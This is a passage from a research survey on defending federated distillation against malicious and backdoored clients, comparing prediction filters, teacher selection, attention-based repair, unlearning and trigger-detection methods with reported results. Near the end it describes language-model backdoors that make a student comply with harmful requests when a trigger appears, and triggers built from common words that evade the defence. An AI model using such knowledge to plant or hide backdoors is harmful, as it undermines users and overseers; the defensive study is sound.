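A server that distils can use defences that a FedAvg server cannot. It can compare the clients' predictions before averaging them, and it can change how the student learns from them. Distillation can also sometimes remove a backdoor, because a backdoored teacher can produce a clean student. Each of these defences depends on an assumption, such as that most clients are honest or that the server has a set of clean images.

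### Filtering the clients' predictions

Malicious clients can hide attacks less easily in predictions than in parameters. A classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities per picture, while its network may have millions of parameters. According to Chang and colleagues, the guaranteed limit on the error that malicious clients can cause under Krum or Bulyan grows with the square root of the number of values each client sends. The limit for their filter, Cronus, doesn't grow with that number, and it holds as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Filtering predictions is also fast. Roux and colleagues needed about three seconds per round for 60,000 images in 100 classes.

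The simplest filter replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions:

$$\mathrm{GM}(Y_1,\dots,Y_m) = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{k=1}^m \|Y_k - y\| .$$

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the clients' predictions, so a distant prediction has no more influence than a nearby one. Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary average. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, 11 honest clients give "dog" a probability of 0.1, and nine Byzantine clients give it 1. The average is 0.505, which predicts "dog", but the geometric median stays at 0.1.

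Taking the median of each class separately can produce probabilities that do not add up to one. If three clients predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the median for every class is 0.1, and the total is only 0.3.

Cronus looks for clients that shift their predictions in the same direction. Malicious clients have to do this to move the average without standing out individually, and it increases the variation in that direction. For each public input, the server therefore finds the direction in which the predictions vary most and discards the quarter of them furthest out along it. It then recalculates the direction and discards more until half remain, and averages those.

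FedRAD counts how often each client's prediction is the median one, and uses the counts as weights when it averages the clients' parameters.

The geometric median and Cronus treat every input separately. ExpGuard, which Roux and colleagues propose, adds up the evidence over all public inputs and carries it from round to round. In each round, client $k$ gets an outlier score $\sigma_k$, and the server updates the client's weight $p_k$ and averages the predictions accordingly:

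$$p_k^{t+1} = p_k^t\, e^{-\sigma_k}, \qquad \bar Y(x) = \frac{\sum_k p_k^{t+1}\, Y_k(x)}{\sum_k p_k^{t+1}} .$$

A client whose score is 0.1 higher than everyone else's in each of ten rounds ends with about 37 per cent of each other client's weight. The best version computes the score from the direction of greatest variation, as Cronus does, but doesn't discard any predictions outright.

The table shows the global model's accuracy (%) on CINIC-10 when nine of 20 clients were Byzantine. Without an attack, accuracy was 80.2%.

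| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Least likely class | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
| Least similar class | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

ExpGuard almost eliminated the effect of the strongest attack. Its memory of past rounds does not explain this by itself, because combining ExpGuard's weights with the geometric median gave 71.9 per cent accuracy, hardly more than the geometric median alone. When the Byzantine clients instead copied whichever honest prediction did the most harm, accuracy with ExpGuard was only about 73 per cent, slightly lower than with a plain average.

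Cronus did worse in Roux and colleagues' tests than in those of its designers, Chang and colleagues, who found that no attack lowered its accuracy by more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four datasets. On CIFAR-10, Roux and colleagues' strongest attack left Cronus at 74.5 per cent accuracy, 13 points below an undefended system that was not under attack. The set-ups differ, but Roux and colleagues also designed their attacks for predictions, whereas several of Chang and colleagues' attacks came from research on parameters.

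Yu and colleagues propose a related defence for systems that share logits. The server estimates what honest clients' logits look like and gives less weight to clients whose logits are far from that estimate. The defence requires most clients to be honest, and Yu and colleagues tested it only on handwritten digits.

### Backdoored clients that agree with honest ones

All these filters detect predictions that differ from those of other clients, but a backdoored client's predictions may not differ on inputs without the trigger. Suppose the honest clients assign "cat" a probability between 0.85 and 0.97 for a picture of a cat, and the client with the grey-square backdoor assigns 0.92. Its prediction is near the middle, so Cronus would probably keep it, and FedRAD might give it extra weight. This is consistent with FedRAD's failure in Fang and Chen's backdoor tests.

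Such a client also hardly changes the soft labels, so the filter misses only whatever faint trace of the backdoor they contain. Hong and colleagues' tests with patches of a photograph showed that such traces can be enough to pass on the backdoor when there is one teacher. To find the traces, however, the researchers trained a classifier on examples with the trigger, and a server does not have such examples.

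In principle, ExpGuard could detect a weak trace by accumulating small differences over many rounds. But an honest client with unusual data would accumulate them too, and might lose its weight before a malicious client does. Roux and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their honest clients data from the same distribution. ExpGuard also has to track each client across rounds, so it would have little data on phones that take part only once or twice.

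Filters should work much better if the distillation data contain the trigger. If one client predicts "truck" for an image of a cat with a grey square and the others predict "cat", the backdoored prediction is an obvious outlier. In the FedMD experiments with text, one malicious client in five spread a backdoor through triggered public examples, but the server averaged the logits without a filter. A filter might have stopped the backdoor in the first rounds. But if most of the honest clients had already learned the backdoor, the correct predictions would be the outliers. Neither case seems to have been tested.

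A prediction filter also doesn't stop a backdoor from spreading through model parameters. In FedDF, the student would still start from an average that includes the backdoored client's parameters, unless the server removed that client from the average too.

### Choosing teachers before distillation

RKD, the defence from Alharbi and colleagues, applies one filter to both the parameter average and the ensemble. Although it is a distillation method, it selects teachers by their parameters. In each round the server does the following:

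1. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's parameters and the current global model, which reduces each client to a single number:

$$s_k = \frac{w_{t+1}^k \cdot w_t}{\|w_{t+1}^k\|\,\|w_t\|} .$$

2. It groups clients with similar scores using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and sets isolated points aside. It keeps the cluster with the highest average similarity.
3. Within that cluster, it takes the median of every parameter and drops the models that are unusually far from it.
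4. It averages the remaining models to obtain the student's starting point.
5. It distils the same models' averaged logits into the student, using unlabelled data. A running average of the student's parameters during this training becomes the new global model.

Only the clients that passed the clustering step receive the new model. The others keep training their own models, or they receive a slightly noisy copy so that they cannot easily tell that the server has flagged them.

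Alharbi and colleagues compared RKD with seven alternatives on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits). The alternatives were FedAvg, FLAME, sign voting, FoolsGold (which penalises clients whose updates are too similar) and the distillation methods FedDF, FedRAD and FedBE. Each malicious client put triggers in half of its data. RKD kept the attack success rate under 17 per cent and accuracy above 80 per cent. Its advantage was clearest when 40 or 60 per cent of the clients were malicious, but the paper doesn't give exact figures for the alternatives. When the clients had similar data and only 20 per cent were malicious, the alternatives resisted some attacks too.

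One of the five attacks, ADBA, was originally designed to make a backdoor survive distillation. RKD's filter may have removed the malicious teachers before distillation began, so its success against ADBA doesn't show that distillation blocked the backdoor. Both filtering steps mattered. With clustering but no median step, RKD still defended against DBA when 20 per cent of the clients were malicious, but was noticeably weaker at 40 per cent.

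The clustering step is sensitive to the minimum cluster size. In a test with 40 per cent malicious clients, the attack succeeded more often when Alharbi and colleagues fixed this size at either 2 or 20 than when they used their own formula. For 30 clients, the formula starts at 6 and falls by one each round until it reaches 2, so from the fifth round on it matches the fixed setting of 2. If the server applied the formula as written, its advantage over that setting came from the first four rounds.

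RKD relies on the current global model. Once that model has a backdoor, malicious clients' models may resemble it more closely than honest clients' models do. RKD can choose a small cluster, so it does not need an honest majority, but it does need clean early global models and unlabelled data similar to the clients' data. Alharbi and colleagues set aside 16 per cent of the training data for this purpose, which few real servers could do.

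A client that RKD excludes has no influence through either parameters or predictions, but a malicious client that passes the filter can still use both. Poisoned distillation data would also affect the student whichever teachers the server chose.

### Repairing a model through its internal signals

Neural attention distillation was designed to remove a backdoor from a single model. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on a small amount of clean, labelled data. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original becomes the student. The student is trained to match both the teacher's answers and the areas of a picture where the teacher's network responds most strongly.

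An image network's intermediate layers consist of channels, each of which produces a grid of numbers, $\phi_i$, with one number for each region of the picture. Adding up their sizes over all the channels gives an attention map:

$$A(\phi) = \sum_i |\phi_i|^p .$$

The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus the distance between the student's and the teacher's maps, after both are scaled to the same length. The clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so the repair works only if this training also changes the neurons that the backdoor uses.

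Ma, Qi and colleagues, in *Fed-NAD* (2024), moved this repair to the clients. Their system has no server, so each client sends its model to all the others and averages the models it receives. Each honest client also trains a teacher on its own data, keeps that teacher private, and uses its attention maps to clean the averaged model before sending it on. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, two of ten clients were malicious. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

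| Attack | Clients' data | FedAvg | Norm clipping | Fed-NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Similar | 99.7 | 84.9 | 24.0 |
| Poisoned training data | Different | 98.3 | 77.1 | 74.0 |
| Neurotoxin | Similar | 99.7 | 71.8 | 27.1 |
| Neurotoxin | Different | 97.9 | 75.2 | 58.2 |

Fed-NAD's accuracy was at most 1.3 percentage points below FedAvg's. The abstract reports that attack success rates fell by 30 to 60 per cent compared with other defences, but when the clients' data differed, Fed-NAD beat norm clipping by only 3 and 17 points. This is probably because each teacher learns from one client's data, and a client with almost no pictures of trucks cannot train a teacher to recognise them well.

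An honest client using Fed-NAD has to trust only its own data, which is an unusually weak requirement. However, malicious clients still send their parameters every round, so the backdoor can return that way and honest clients have to keep repeating the repair. In the rough model from earlier, Fed-NAD lowers $r$, the fraction of the backdoor that survives honest training. In a system like FedDF, that would also give the server teachers that carry less of the backdoor in the next round.

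The choice of student matters as much as the choice of teacher. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, studied encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other classifiers to use. Distilling poisoned encoders on a small set of clean data reduced the average attack success rate from 80.9 to 27.5 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. They considered three starting points for the student. The poisoned encoder itself keeps the most accuracy but may also keep the backdoor, and an untrained network has no backdoor but performs poorly. The best compromise was a network first trained briefly on the clean data.

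A standard FedDF student is much like the poisoned encoder, since it starts from an average that may already contain the backdoor. Han and colleagues' best option would keep the backdoor from reaching the FedDF student through the averaged parameters, but it needs trusted data for the initial training, and FedDF's accuracy falls when the student does not start from the average.

### Subtracting an attacker and repairing the damage

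Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, start from a situation in which the operator has identified the attacker, but only after the attacker has taken part in many rounds. The server keeps a running total of each client's updates. If client $a$ turns out to be malicious, the server subtracts that client's share from the final global model $w_K$:

$$w' = w_K - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \Delta_{t,a} .$$

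Removing the attacker's updates damages the model, because the honest clients computed their later updates on a model that included them. The server then repairs the damaged model $w'$ by distillation on unlabelled images without triggers, with $w'$ as the student and the backdoored model $w_K$ as the teacher.

In the experiments, one of ten clients was malicious, all ten had similar data, and the distillation data came from the same distribution. The table gives accuracy and attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative.

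| Task | Measure | Backdoored model | After subtraction | After distillation | Retrained without the attacker | Distilled from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy | 98.9 | 93.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | Attack success | 98.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Accuracy | 84.1 | 32.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Attack success | 96.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
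| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | Accuracy | 78.8 | 37.3 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | Attack success | 86.9 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| GTSRB | Accuracy | 99.7 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 98.3 |
| GTSRB | Attack success | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 92.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 88.1 |
| IMDB | Attack success | 100 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 12.3 |

The zeros after subtraction are weak evidence on the harder image tasks, because the models barely worked at that stage. The figures after distillation are more informative. They are about as good as those from retraining from scratch without the attacker, even though the only teacher had a strong backdoor.

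Wu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a backdoored teacher, by definition, behaves like a clean model on pictures without the trigger, so the student does not learn to respond to the trigger from its soft labels. This does not always hold, because other researchers have transferred backdoors through soft labels for trigger-free inputs. The explanation is more plausible here because the distillation pictures resembled the training data, and Hong and colleagues found little transfer under those conditions.

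The linear approximation from earlier suggests why the repair can restore accuracy without the backdoor. Let $u$ be the part that the server subtracted, so the student starts at $w_K - u$. Distillation restores only the part of $u$ that affects the logits on the distillation data, which is $Pu$. The student therefore ends at

$$w_K - u + Pu = w_K - (I-P)\,u ,$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. If the backdoor lies mainly in directions that ordinary pictures do not detect, it stays removed. If ordinary pictures do detect some of those directions, distillation brings part of the backdoor back. A whole training run's worth of updates is too large for the approximation to be accurate, so this is only a rough guide.

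Training students from random parameters closely resembles the single-teacher tests described earlier. Most of these students acquired little of the backdoor. The highest rate was 14.7 per cent, for MobileNet, about ten points higher than for retraining, although this student also made more ordinary mistakes.

In another comparison, the honest clients simply continued training the backdoored model without the attacker. The attack success rate fell only from 96.2 to 94.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, and stayed at 100 per cent on IMDB. An established backdoor can therefore survive honest training almost intact, which makes a high value of $r$ more plausible.

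Wu and colleagues also added triggered pictures to the distillation data. On MNIST, the student stayed clean as long as fewer than 10 per cent of the pictures contained the trigger. They consider this a comfortable margin even for triggers that occur naturally, such as racing stripes, which they found on only 21 of 6,000 pictures. The threshold can't be assumed to hold for other systems, because in Fu and colleagues' experiments with language models, 0.5 per cent was enough to transfer a backdoor.

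The repair can also fail if the server misses some of the attackers working together. In a test on MNIST, four attackers each contributed one part of a combined trigger, and the server had to subtract at least two of them to disable it. When the four had separate triggers and targets, subtracting one attacker did not weaken the others' backdoors, but distillation then reduced them to a low level. This suggests that distillation on clean data can sometimes weaken a backdoor already in the student, even when the teacher has it too.

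The server has to trust that it has identified the attacker correctly and that its data is clean. It also needs each client's separate update, which secure aggregation would hide. Wu and colleagues' method assumes that the global model changes only through averaged updates, but a FedDF model also changes during distillation. Subtracting the attacker's updates would not remove what earlier students learned from the attacker's predictions. The server would also have to repeat the earlier distillation steps without that teacher, or show that the final repair removes the effects of those predictions.

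### Changing how the student learns

Hong and colleagues developed a defence for cases where the only available teacher may be backdoored and there is no clean data. One part tests the distillation inputs, and the other corrects the student.

The test relies on channel shuffling. The defender makes a copy of the teacher and mixes up the order of the channels in its last few layers. An ordinary prediction depends on many channels, so shuffling usually ruins it. A backdoor tends to depend on strong signals in a few channels, so the prediction for a triggered picture often survives. With $\tilde p(x)$ for the shuffled copy's probabilities, each input gets the score

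$$s(x) = \log \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p(x) \,\|\, p(x)\big),$$

and a low score is suspicious. In one test, a triggered picture scored lower than a clean one 98 per cent of the time.

If a generator makes the distillation data, the defender rewards the generator for images whose predictions change under shuffling. If the data are patches of a photograph, the defender gives suspicious patches less weight in the student's training. Some shuffles fail to reveal the backdoor, so the defender first checks whether a shuffled copy gives unusually low scores to at least 2 per cent of a set of synthetic images. If it doesn't, the defender tries another shuffle, up to eight times.

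The correction comes near the end of training and uses only the student. The defender searches for one small pattern $\delta$ that changes the student's predictions as much as possible when added to many different inputs. Training then makes the student ignore it:

$$\min_v \max_\delta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_i; v) \,\|\, q(x_i+\delta; v)\big).$$

A trigger is such a pattern, so the search may find something close to it even if the defender does not know what the trigger looks like. The table gives results for the complete defence on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

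| Distillation data | Trigger | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (ZSKT) | Corner grid | 96.9 → 0.7 | 71.9 → 68.3 |
| Synthetic (ZSKT) | Watermark | 93.9 → 22.5 | 82.7 → 78.2 |
| Synthetic (CMI) | Watermark | 99.0 → 8.0 | 89.1 → 79.8 |
| Photograph patches | Corner grid | 99.6 → 14.5 | 79.8 → 78.2 |
| Photograph patches | Watermark | 100 → 21.8 | 82.3 → 62.3 |

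The defence weakened every backdoor in the table, but in the last case it also lowered accuracy by 20 points. Both the shuffling test and the correction are necessary. For the corner grid with ZSKT, the shuffling test alone reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.3 per cent, while the correction alone left it at 76.2 per cent. For the watermark, the success rate was 57.0 per cent with the shuffling test alone, 44.1 per cent with the correction alone and 22.5 per cent with both.

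The shuffling test requires the teacher's weights, so it could work in FedDF or DENSE, where the server would have to shuffle each client's model separately, but not in FedMD or FedZGE. The correction needs only the student and some inputs, so a server could also use it when clients send only predictions. It might even weaken a backdoor that came from parameter averaging, because the search does not depend on how the student acquired the pattern. These are inferences, as Hong and colleagues tested single teachers and leave ensembles in federated learning to later work. The search might miss a trigger that is not a small, fixed pattern.

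For language models, Fu and colleagues alter the teacher's answers instead. Their defence removes large differences between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger, which carry the backdoor, before the student can learn from them. The defender looks for uncommon words in each prompt $x$ and replaces them with synonyms, with help from a language model, to get a version $x^R$ with the same meaning. The student answers the original prompt. At each token, the teacher gives one set of probabilities for the original prompt, $p_k$, and another for the rewritten one, $p_k^R$. The defender measures how far apart they are:

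$$s_k = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, M_k) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_k^R \,\|\, M_k), \qquad M_k = \tfrac12\,(p_k + p_k^R).$$

If $s_k$ exceeds a threshold, the student learns from $p_k^R$, and otherwise from $p_k$. The best-performing threshold was 0.0025, which is strict. For example, suppose the teacher can only choose between two next words, refusal and compliance. If the original wording lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.1, $s_k$ is about 0.37. Even a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 gives about 0.0029, which is just over the threshold. A lower threshold harmed the student's normal performance, and with a higher one, more of the backdoor reached the student.

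When 2 per cent of the prompts contained the trigger, the defence reduced the student's compliance with triggered harmful requests from 89.2 to 15.0 per cent. Compliance without the trigger fell from 15.8 to 5.0 per cent. Fine-tuning the student on clean data left compliance with triggered requests at 55.0 per cent, and ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, left it at 30.8 per cent. ONION reduced the gap between triggered and untriggered compliance to 9.2 points, about the same as the defence's 10.0, but its student complied with more harmful requests overall.

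The defender can use a backdoored teacher as long as it behaves normally once the trigger is removed and the defender can query it on rewritten prompts. A federated server that holds the clients' models could do this for each teacher separately. The defence would not help with parameters that the student has already inherited from the average. There is also no obvious way to apply it to images, which have no equivalent of synonyms.

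The main weakness of this defence is the assumption that triggers are uncommon words. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from common words, which the defender would leave in place. Both versions of the prompt would then contain the trigger, and the teacher's probabilities would hardly differ between them.
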